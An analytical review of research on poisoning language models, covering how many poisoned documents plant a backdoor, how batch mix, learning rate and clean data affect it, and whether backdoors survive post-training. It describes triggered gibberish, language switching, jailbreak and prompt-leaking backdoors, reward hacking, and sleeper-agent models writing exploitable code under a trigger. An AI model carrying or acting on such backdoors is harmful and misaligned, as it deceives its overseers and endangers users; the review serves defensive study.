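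Later results suggest that they do. In Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents, agents of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B never produced the planted command in response to the trigger. These runs don't directly test the 2025 finding, because the documents were much shorter and held about an eighth as many tokens in total. The team also trained only one model per setting and measured the result after post-training. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents suffice for agents.

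*SilentCall* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which a 4B model learned to make a hidden tool call. As in the 2025 study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when there were few clean ones, and success became common only from about 1,000. The required number may therefore be roughly constant for each behaviour but differ greatly between behaviours. In that case, the main finding of Souly and colleagues would still hold, but the figure of 250 would be specific to backdoors that produce gibberish.

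SoftTalker, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, suggested why the number of documents needed stays constant. If the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, the size of the rest of the training set shouldn't matter, because no other text shows the model what follows the trigger.

This can't be the whole explanation, because clean text can still overwrite what a model has learned, and it also strengthens the model's tendency to continue a passage sensibly. But the trigger's rarity in ordinary text is an important condition. If an attacker used the name of a real city as the trigger, every ordinary page about that city would teach the model to write normally after the name. A larger training set would contain more of those pages, so the attacker might well need more poison. Souly and colleagues did not test this, since the trigger in their language-switching runs was also a phrase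 that ordinary text almost never contains. They acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors.

Souly and colleagues tested the 72 models straight after pretraining, whereas people normally use models that have been trained further. The researchers say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they had not shown that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. So 250 documents are enough to backdoor a pretrained model, but backdooring a finished chatbot might take more, or post-training might remove the backdoor.

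### Whether attacks get easier as training sets grow

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models get larger, because the attacker needs about the same number of documents but has more places to plant them. Their experiment supports the claim about the number of documents. It did not test how easily an attacker could plant them, because the team put the poison directly into the training data.

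Suppose an attacker publishes *M* pages and a share *s* of them ends up in the training data. If 250 documents are enough, the attacker needs *M* = 250/*s*, which is 25,000 pages when *s* is 1%. A developer who doubles the training set by collecting twice as much of the web might raise *s* to 2%, and the attacker would then need only 12,500 pages. The paper's conclusion holds in this situation.

But developers can also enlarge a training set with licensed books or text that other models have generated, neither of which gives the attacker a new place to publish. They may also filter web pages more strictly, which would lower *s* and increase the attacker's work. In the passage that The Independent quoted, Mavroudis and Hicks suggest that creating 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles would be relatively easy. But Wikipedia's editors would also have to leave the articles in place long enough for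 a developer to copy them.

The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion Mavroudis gave Nolan, that defenders should stop assuming a dataset's size alone is enough to protect them. Extra clean text gave no visible protection against the gibberish backdoor anywhere in the range tested.

Anthropic expects the findings to help defenders more than attackers, since it sees access to the training data as the attackers' main obstacle. It describes a shortcut in which an attacker uses one very long page, but the suite can't show whether that would work as well as 250 separate ones. The team gave all the poisoned documents the same template and scattered them at random through the training data, so training on more poisoned text also meant more separate exposures to the trigger.

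## How batch mix, order and learning rate affect whether a backdoor is learned

Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data of all 72 models in their suite. Whether a model learns a backdoor might depend on how many poisoned documents share a batch, whether they come early or late in training, and how high the learning rate is. The team tested these factors in experiments that needed less compute, in which they resumed training a half-trained model or fine-tuned a finished chatbot.

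### Resuming a half-trained model

The half-trained model is the 6.9B member of the *Pythia* suite. Its developers published 154 checkpoints of it, along with the training code and the data in its original order. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The developers also repeated the last 7% of training for several models on data with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, to see how the models' gender bias would change.

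Resuming training faithfully requires the optimizer's saved state as well as the model's parameters. The optimizer is the algorithm that updates the parameters after each batch. It uses the batch's gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the model's errors, and running averages of earlier gradients. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, warn that the first few batches have an unduly large effect if the optimizer starts without these averages. This could distort much of the result in a run of 100 steps (a step is one batch and its update), so Souly and colleagues loaded the saved optimizer state too.

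Resumed runs are a poor test of forgetting because their poisoned sequences come so close together. Even at the lowest poison rate, they averaged about one poisoned sequence per batch. In the training of the 13B models with 250 poisoned documents, by contrast, the gap between poisoned documents was roughly 500 *Pythia* batches.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why the gaps between poisoned examples may matter. The researchers resumed training OLMo models and inserted passages about invented people and places into the data. Each time a model saw a passage, it assigned the invented facts a higher probability, but the gain shrank until the next encounter. The researchers infer that if the encounters are too far apart, a model never learns the fact, however long it trains. A short training run with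 frequent poisoned examples can't test whether backdoors have a similar limit.

### Measuring a switch to German

In the poisoned sequences, English text changes to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues used three measures to test whether the model had learned to do the same:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts with the trigger after which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger after which it stays in English.
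- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but different string after which it stays in English.

The last measure, near-trigger accuracy, shows how precise the backdoor is. A model that wrote verse about soup after any unfamiliar village name could have perfect clean accuracy on ordinary prompts, but its near-trigger accuracy would be low. Users would also be more likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

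Poisoning did not lower the *Pythia* model's clean accuracy. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat while the model trained on fully poisoned batches, but recovered quickly once clean training resumed. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

### Sparse and dense batches

In one set of runs, the team continued training for 300 steps at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models had similar success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned sequences. A model trained at 0.1% had to process fifty times as much text to reach that number as one trained at 5%, but the extra clean text made little difference.

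The poison rate depends on how often a poisoned batch comes up and how much of that batch is poison. To separate the two effects, the team resumed training for 100 steps with a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and made 10%, 25% or 50% of each such batch poison. The table shows roughly how much poison each combination would supply over the full 100 steps.

| Poison in a poisoned batch | Every step | Every second step | Every fifth step |
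|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,240 samples in 100 updates | 5,120 in 50 | 2,048 in 20 |
| 25% | 25,600 samples in 100 updates | 12,800 in 50 | 5,120 in 20 |
| 50% | 51,200 samples in 100 updates | 25,600 in 50 | 10,240 in 20 |

When the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch was held fixed, models needed about the same number of poisoned samples to learn the backdoor whether there were no clean batches between the poisoned ones or four. They needed more poisoned samples in total when half of each poisoned batch was poison than when a tenth was.

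Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Each update averages over a whole batch, so 500 sequences with the same backdoor push the parameters in much the same direction as 100 would, and the optimizer limits the size of each update. Any further learning then requires another poisoned batch. Under this hypothesis, 10,240 poisoned samples spread over 100 updates should work better than the same number packed into 20.

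The team's plots against training steps support this, since denser batches only slightly reduced the number of steps needed. If only the sample count mattered, going from 10% to 50% poison would have cut the steps to a fifth. Within this grid, the number of poisoned updates therefore seems to predict success better than the number of poisoned samples. The paper's summary that the properties of the mixture have a minimal effect is right about spacing but understates the effect of density.

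The difference between the number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned updates would seldom matter in a realistic attack. When poison is rare, almost every poisoned document is the only one in its batch, so 250 documents produce about 250 poisoned updates. The main suite therefore can't show which number counts. The difference would matter for Anthropic's shortcut of a single very long page. If the hypothesis is correct, that page should work much less well than 250 separate ones, unless the developer's program splits it and scatters the pieces.

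### What batch size adds

Two fine-tuning studies varied the batch size and got opposite results. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that describe code in words. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. At a batch size of 1, a poisoned example is the only example in its update.

This is weaker evidence for the gradient-step hypothesis than it first appears, because using batches of 32 barely changes the number of poisoned updates. With one poisoned example in a thousand, a batch that size rarely contains two. But each poisoned update now also includes 31 clean examples, and training makes far fewer updates overall. A fixed number of poisoned updates is therefore not enough if each of them is weak.

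In *Homeopathic Learning*, models trained with small batches were less likely to learn the backdoor. The researchers mixed 500 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones and trained three models at each batch size. None of the nine models trained at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 learned the backdoor, although they made more updates than the models with larger batches. One of three learned it to some extent at 128, and two of three did at 256. The transition came at about one poisoned example per batch, but this wasn't a strict limit. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor appeared even when there was only about one in every two batches. The poison was also unusually subtle, because the planted behaviour was answering in German but the poisoned examples were lists of numbers with no German in them.

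A finding by Chang and colleagues may reconcile the two results. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each encounter with an invented fact had a larger immediate effect, but the model forgot faster. Small batches would then help an attacker whose poison is strong or frequent, but hurt one whose poison is weak and widely spaced. Nobody has tested this on backdoors.

### Early, middle and late checkpoints

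If training on clean text makes a model resistant to poison, the same poison should have less effect on a later checkpoint, which has trained on far more clean text. Souly and colleagues tested this on *Pythia* checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 batches, or about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint on up to ten fully poisoned batches, with three seeds.

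All three checkpoints reached a high success rate after four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean text had no visible effect. For this comparison, the team used the low learning rate from late in training. When they restored each checkpoint's original rate, the number of batches needed stayed roughly the same, though results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

Four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, a very concentrated dose. Because the amount of poison changed in such large steps, the experiment could miss a moderate difference between checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint was also almost a quarter of the way through training, so the experiment did not test a model that had barely begun to learn language.

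Studies of ordinary learning give mixed evidence on whether later checkpoints learn more from the same text. Chang and colleagues found that OLMo-7B learned invented facts about equally well after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with the same learning rate each time. Huang and colleagues found that later *Pythia* checkpoints memorised longer stretches of inserted text, but they tested checkpoints from earlier in training, after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. The last of these had trained on about 168 billion tokens, almost the same number as Chang and colleagues' first checkpoint. A model's ability to learn from new text may therefore improve early in pretraining and then level off. Reciting a passage word for word is also harder than switching language, and may benefit more from extra training.

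*Pythia* found that the passages its 12B model memorised were spread evenly over the training data. An attacker's choice of where to place poison in pretraining therefore probably has little effect on whether the model learns the backdoor, though it could affect whether the backdoor survives the remaining training.

### Fine-tuning two chatbots

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The data contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests with refusals, and the rest was harmless instructions.

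When the poison was mixed in at random, the backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even though the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold. The models still refused most harmful requests without the trigger, including those with a string similar to it. The number of refusals in the training data always matched the number of poisoned examples, so for a given amount of poison, larger datasets added harmless instructions but no refusals. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data does little to weaken this backdoor, but not what extra refusals would do. Clean examples that closely resemble the poison can even strengthen the backdoor.

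The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the jailbreak backdoor. The team can't explain why, since OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

The team also taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German, as in the *Pythia* runs. The success rate passed 80% after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This is a poison rate of 5% to 9% in the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest. The batch size was 1, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples also meant 50 to 90 poisoned updates. The *Pythia* model needed only about four poisoned updates to learn the same behaviour, but those contained some 4,000 poisoned samples. The two experiments therefore differ in both the number of poisoned samples and the number of poisoned updates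 needed, though the models and training methods also differ.

Close to the minimum dose, the random seed can strongly affect how well a model learns the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, four models fine-tuned on the same mixture with different seeds finished with almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Learning rate

A higher learning rate lets a model learn a backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,000 examples through OpenAI's service, setting its learning rate multiplier to values from 1 to 16. The model needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success in switching language at the lowest setting, and 20 at the highest. A sixteenfold increase in learning rate therefore reduced the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of only 4.5.

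Llama showed the same tendency. A single choice in the recipe can change the number of poisoned samples needed severalfold, while a hundredfold change in clean data barely affects it. A figure such as 250 documents therefore may not hold for a model with a different recipe. The *Pythia* checkpoints showed no clear sign that poison has less effect at the low learning rates of late pretraining, but the test was crude because it used fully poisoned batches.

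### Poison at the start or the end

An attacker's poisoned examples might all end up in one part of the fine-tuning data. To test whether position matters, the team placed Llama's poisoned examples and the matching refusals at the start of fine-tuning, at the end, or at random positions throughout. The attack worked best with random placement.

The gradient-step hypothesis could explain this. The batch size was 32, so 20 poisoned examples and their 20 refusals fit in two batches when they are grouped together. When they are scattered among 10,000 examples, the 20 poisoned examples contribute to about 20 updates.

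Placing the poisoned examples at the end of training worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily over the run, random placement still worked, but placement at the end did not, because the updates had become too small by then.

With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, a result that remains unexplained. One would expect the reverse, since a model poisoned at the start then trains on thousands of clean examples, which tend to weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the clean examples somehow make the model harder to poison. In support, they found that poisoning at the end took fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000.

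The optimizer may be part of the explanation. Fine-tuning normally begins with a fresh optimizer, so Huang and colleagues' warning that the first few batches have an outsized effect would apply to the two batches that contain the poison. The team did not test this, and it wouldn't explain why the amount of earlier clean data matters.

The result may also be weaker than it sounds, because the 20 examples at the start probably left only a partial backdoor. Elsewhere in the same appendix, the team describes poison at the start as mostly ineffective, and enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed nearly all of the backdoor.

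### A formula for the success rate

Souly and colleagues also fitted equations to their results with symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for a simple one that matches the data. Let *n* be the total number of training examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the program found

ASR = (2/*n*)<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* = 0.9<sup>*b*</sup>.

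Without poison, *q* is 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is close to zero. Each poisoned example multiplies *q* by 0.9, and as *q* approaches zero the success rate approaches 100%. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for *b* gives

*b* = ln( ln(*n*/2) / ln 1.25 ) / ln(1/0.9).

For *n* = 1,000, ln(*n*/2) is about 6.21 and *b* is about 32. For *n* = 100,000, ln(*n*/2) is about 10.8 and *b* is about 37. A hundred times as much data requires only five more poisoned examples, because *b* depends on the logarithm of a logarithm of *n*. If the attack needed a fixed share of the data, the larger dataset would require 3,200 poisoned examples.

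The next table applies the same calculation to all three of the team's equations.

| Experiment | Fitted success rate | *b* for 80% at *n* = 1,000 | *b* for 80% at *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, switching to German | (2/*n*)<sup>*q*</sup>, *q* = 0.9<sup>*b*</sup> | 32 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests | 0.86 × *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>, *q* = 0.86<sup>*b*</sup> | 30 | 34 |
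| Resumed *Pythia*, switching to German | 0.0047<sup>*q*</sup>, *q* = 0.37<sup>*b*</sup> | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The first row doesn't agree with the team's measurements, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples. At 50 examples and *n* = 1,000, the formula already predicts 97% success. Rounding could explain the gap, since the paper gives the base of *q* to only one decimal place. A base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give about 54 poisoned examples for the smaller dataset and 63 for the larger.

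In the *Pythia* row, *b* is almost certainly measured in batches of 1,024 poisoned sequences. A value of 3.2 fits the checkpoint experiment, where success was high after four fully poisoned batches. It can't be a number of samples, although the paper labels it that way.

The equations are therefore more useful for describing the shape of the trend than for calculating how much poison a model can withstand. Souly and colleagues caution that many different functions would fit the tested range equally well, and that adding or removing a few data points, or letting the program use other mathematical operations, can produce a different equation. The double logarithm is based on only three dataset sizes. The GPT-3.5-Turbo data show that the required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly, if at all, as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but not what form that growth takes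 or whether it continues at the scale of pretraining.

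## When clean data and the share of poison do matter

Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents plants a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data. Two studies from autumn 2026 describe effects that don't follow this rule. In one, the general quality of poisoned models fell further as the share of poison in the training data grew. In the other, poisoned examples that did almost nothing alone produced a backdoor once researchers added clean examples.

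### Measuring the loss of general quality

Halder and colleagues pretrained models with 135M, 388M, 490M, 774M and 1.29B parameters, using the OLMo design. Their poisoned documents are short chats in which the user's message contains a trigger. In one set of runs the assistant replies with random characters, and in the other it replies in French. The team inserted these chats at random positions until they made up the chosen share of the tokens.

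The team measured the damage Δ every 500 steps. Δ is the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text compared with its clean twin. The test text doesn't contain the trigger, so a model that wrote gibberish only after the trigger could have a Δ close to zero.

For both kinds of poison, a power law in the poison rate *ε* fits the results well:

Δ ≈ *C* *ε*<sup>*a*</sup>.

The constant *C* sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent *a* sets how fast damage grows with the poison rate. Doubling the rate doubles the damage if *a* is 1, multiplies it by 2.8 if *a* is 1.5 and quadruples it if *a* is 2.

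The fitted exponents are not whole numbers, and they vary across the suite. The exponent *a* started near 1 in both smaller and larger models, then fell during training in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher in larger models. Poisoning can therefore damage a larger model more than a smaller one at high poison rates but less at low rates, because a higher exponent makes the damage shrink faster as the rate falls.

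The comparison between sizes is flawed because the 1.29B model's training length doesn't follow the rule the team used to set training lengths. That rule predates Chinchilla and increases the amount of data much more slowly than model size. It gives the 1.29B model about 20 billion tokens, but the model's listed budget is 39.9 billion. Since *a* also changes during training, some of the difference between this model and the others may come from its longer run.

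The fits alone also can't show that the poison rate matters more than the count. At any point in training, all the models of one size have processed the same number of tokens, so doubling the rate also doubles the number of poisoned documents. The better reason to think in terms of the rate is theoretical. Training minimises the average loss over all the text, and the poison's weight in that average is its share of the text.

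### Why the exponent should be a whole number

A simple argument predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Suppose a model has one parameter, and its loss on clean text is lowest when that parameter is *θ*<sub>0</sub>.

1. Near its lowest point, the clean loss has the shape of a bowl. Moving the parameter a small distance *d* from *θ*<sub>0</sub> raises the clean loss by ½*Hd*², where *H* is the curvature of the bowl.
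2. With poison in the data, training minimises (1 − *ε*) × clean loss + *ε* × poison loss.
3. At *θ*<sub>0</sub> the poison loss is generally not at its own minimum but has some slope *g*. The combined loss is lowest where the two pulls cancel, which for small *ε* means *Hd* + *εg* = 0. The parameter therefore shifts by *d* = −*εg*/*H*, in proportion to the poison rate.
4. Putting this shift into the first step gives a rise in clean loss of *ε*²*g*²/(2*H*).

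When the damage is small, Δ is almost equal to the rise in loss, so it grows as *ε*². Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would therefore reduce the damage to a hundredth.

Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters and call it an "analyticity barrier". A function is analytic if a power series describes it exactly near a given point. Such a series contains *ε*, *ε*², *ε*³ and so on, but never *ε*<sup>1.5</sup>, so a more complicated loss of this kind can't produce a fractional exponent either. If a model stops training before it reaches the bottom of the bowl, there is an extra term proportional to *ε*, and the exponent at very low rates becomes 1, which is still a whole number.

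Earlier work had assumed that the effect of bad data varies smoothly with its amount. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) define a dataset's quality as 1 minus the share of corrupted tokens, so one with 10% corrupted tokens has a quality of 90%. Halder and colleagues object that this approach does not explain how the exponent could be a fraction.

### How rare, extreme data can produce a fraction

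Their own explanation relies on heavy tails. A quantity has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but common enough to noticeably affect the average. Suppose the chance that the quantity exceeds *u* falls as *u*<sup>−*q*</sup>, with *q* greater than 1, and that a learning method clips every value above a cutoff *τ*.

Clipping loses some of the signal in the rare clean examples. This error shrinks as *τ*<sup>−(*q*−1)</sup> when the cutoff rises. But a higher cutoff also lets each poisoned example pull harder, and in the simplest case the total pull grows as *ετ*. The best cutoff makes the two errors about equal:

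*τ*<sup>−(*q*−1)</sup> = *ετ*, which gives *τ* = *ε*<sup>−1/*q*</sup>.

Each error is then about *ε*<sup>1−1/*q*</sup>. The damage goes with the square of the error, so

*a* = 2 − 2/*q*.

If *q* is 3, the exponent is 4/3, and a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage about 22-fold instead of 100-fold. With a lighter tail, *q* is larger and the exponent is closer to 2. The argument works only if the cutoff changes with the poison rate.

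The team then worked out a complete example, a linear regression on heavy-tailed data, and found a second exponent. The formula above holds when there are many examples per parameter. When the numbers of examples and parameters are comparable, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2), or 0.6 if *q* is 3, so a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage only fourfold.

With plenty of data, every parameter receives many clean examples that dilute the poisoned ones. When data is scarce, most parameters receive no poison, but those that do have too few clean examples to outweigh it. In that case, a lower poison rate damages fewer parameters, but damages each of them almost as badly. Simulations matched both formulas.

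Halder and colleagues warn that the fitted law may change when the poison rate *ε* becomes very small, as it is in backdoor attacks. They deliberately used higher rates than the attack studies did. At the lowest rates they tried, the power law was steadier in the larger models.

### What the theory proves about language models

The barrier, the clipping argument and the two regression exponents are theorems about idealised models. The application to language models depends on further assumptions.

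In this application, limited training time acts as the cutoff. The team approximates the loss around a late checkpoint as a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. During training, the parameters soon settle along the steep directions but hardly move along the flat ones, so a run of length *T* has little effect in directions with curvature below about 1/*T*. This part follows mathematically from the approximation.

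The team then assumes that there are enough flat directions to form a heavy tail, and that the remaining clean signal and the poison's influence both follow power laws along them. To test the first assumption, they measured the curvature of one 168M-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens and found a tail that looks like a power law. They acknowledge that several of the other assumptions have no experimental support yet.

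They also assume that training ends near the time when the two effects balance, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment. The balancing time is later for lower poison rates, but each fitted curve compares models after nearly the same amount of training, so the models can't all be at their balancing times. At a fixed time, the team's formula for the damage is just a term in *ε* plus a term in *ε*².

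Over a limited range, such a sum can look like a power law with a fractional exponent. For example, *ε* + 10*ε*² grows like *ε*<sup>1.5</sup> around a poison rate of 10%, even without a heavy tail. Fitted exponents between 1 and 2 are therefore weak evidence for the heavy-tail theory. Adding two positive terms of this kind can't produce exponents below 1, so those found in the smaller models need another explanation.

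### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can also strengthen a behaviour rather than dilute it. *Homeopathic Learning*, the November 2026 study by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, reports that extra clean examples strengthened a persona and other behaviours.

In its main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular name. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, for prompts without the name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt contained the name and never if it didn't.

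The extra training steps don't explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long had no effect. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to 4% at most. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and disappeared when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

Another experiment studied misalignment, which here means roughly that a model's answers show harmful aims. In the poisoned examples, an assistant reward hacks, meaning it games the criterion for grading its work instead of doing the task properly. Each poisoned example also includes an inoculation prompt, which explicitly requests the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns less of it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced this technique. The clean examples are the original model's answers to similar tasks under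 an ordinary assistant prompt.

Every training set had 970 examples. After training only on poisoned examples, which showed reward hacking, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When only 194 of the examples (20%) were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. The rate for this second model stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt and was 9.5% under a different prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt.

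These figures are averages of three runs, each scored by another model at the checkpoint where misalignment was highest. The absolute rates are therefore higher than they would be at a typical checkpoint, but the runs without clean data were also scored at their highest point.

The effect depended strongly on what the clean examples contained:

| Clean examples, making up 80% of the training set | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
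|---|---|
| The original model's answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

A developer who suspects that a dataset is poisoned might test it by fine-tuning a model on that dataset alone. That test could reveal almost nothing here, even though the same data produces a backdoor when mixed with ordinary examples.

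### Why contrast helps

In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the behaviour. If the model connects German with the task, an ordinary question that mentions the name won't produce German. The clean lists contain the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, so the trigger must account for the German.

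The researchers express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. The task affects many features of an example and the name only a few, so a small coefficient on the task can explain the behaviour more cheaply than a large one on the name. Let *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> be the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and let *q* now measure how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

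*L* = 1 / (1 + *w*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *w*/(*v* + *q* *n*<sub>c</sub>)),

where *w* and *v* are the strengths of the penalties on the trigger and the task. With the study's illustrative values, *w* = 1,500 and *v* = 50, and with 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean ones, *L* is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 clean examples, 69% with 10,000 and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 3%.

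After that, more clean data makes hardly any difference, since *L* can't exceed 77% with this number of poisoned examples, and the strength of the backdoor depends almost entirely on that number. This could reconcile the study with the near-constant count. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents begin with ordinary text, and pretraining data contains a vast amount of such text without the trigger, so their models may already have had enough contrast that more would make little difference. Nobody has tested this explanation.

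Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that putting harmless examples under the inoculation prompt can weaken the link between that prompt and the unwanted behaviour. This supports the idea that the contrast matters more than the mere presence of clean examples, since harmless examples seem to strengthen a backdoor when they lack the trigger but weaken it when they contain the trigger.

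The regression, which the researchers treat as a simplified hypothesis, doesn't explain several results. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, but it never did so when the researchers replaced the usual optimizer with a simpler one. The regression doesn't include the optimizer.

The evidence for language models also comes entirely from fine-tuning two small models (4B and 8B parameters) on poison the researchers constructed. In all but one set of runs, they trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters, it learned the backdoor but usually lost it later in the run. Pretraining also changes every parameter, so the effect might not last there.

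Other fine-tuning studies have found that clean data weakens poison. *Homeopathic Learning* cites work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. It also cites a study in which a hidden preference almost stopped passing from one model to another when a quarter of the data came from a model without that preference.

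### Three different outcomes

A model can learn a triggered behaviour without connecting it to the trigger in general. *Homeopathic Learning* shows this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

The trained network labelled almost all new patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, so it had learned the planted behaviour. But it did the same for only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that share to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. Tests on only the digits 0 to 4 would have shown no effect from the clean data.

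| Outcome | What researchers test | Likely effect of more clean data with the same amount of poison |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns a triggered behaviour | inputs similar to the poison, with the trigger | little, over the range tested |
| The model gets worse in general | ordinary text without the trigger | less damage, because the poison rate falls |
| The model ties the behaviour to the trigger itself | new kinds of input, with the trigger | a stronger backdoor, if the clean data has the same task but lacks the trigger |

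The prediction of less damage is theoretical, because Halder and colleagues did not add clean text while holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. If the prediction is right, adding clean text could leave the backdoor at full strength while making the poisoned documents' effect on ordinary text too small to notice.

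## Whether pretraining poison survives training into a chatbot

Post-training leaves some planted behaviours almost intact and nearly erases others. In the first suite to test this, a gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts after SFT and DPO. In a later suite, a planted preference for one brand lost most of its strength after SFT alone.

### The sleeper agents study

The question goes back to Hubinger and colleagues' January 2024 "sleeper agents" study. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes it, the researchers built models that wrote secure code if the prompt stated one year and exploitable code if it stated the next. When the prompt stated the later year, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Other models had a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker of deployment.

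The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. None worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs became less likely to set off the backdoor. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger could have concluded that the training had worked.

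Souly and colleagues' account of the study says the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. They also report that SFT was the most effective removal method, especially in smaller models.

However, Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues object that this took large amounts of malicious data, and that it's unclear whether a real attacker could tamper with a model between pretraining and safety training. Hubinger and colleagues' study shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned well, but not whether a small share of poisoned web text would produce such a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on removing backdoors by fine-tuning as mixed.

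### The first test from scratch

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing experiment in October 2024. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models into chatbots on clean data. For SFT, they used one collection of conversations to make the models helpful and the preferred answers from another to make them safe, after filtering out unsafe answers. They then ran DPO on the same two collections.

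The team called an attack persistent if, after both stages, it had a measurable effect compared with unpoisoned models. By that definition, three of the four attacks persisted at 0.1%.

| Planted behaviour | What the team measured | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | share of triggered replies with perplexity above 100 | up to 100% |
| Repeating the private prompt | share of the prompt that reappears in the reply | more than a handcrafted request extracts from clean models, except at 604M |
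| Complying with harmful requests | share of triggered replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | no measurable rise over clean models |
| Holding a biased belief | share of comparisons in which the planted answer is more probable than its opposite | a consistent rise over clean models, of about 25 percentage points at most |

Without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish no more often than clean models, and the team found no significant differences between them on standard benchmarks. The backdoor worked in the chatbots' conversation format even though that format appeared nowhere in the poison.

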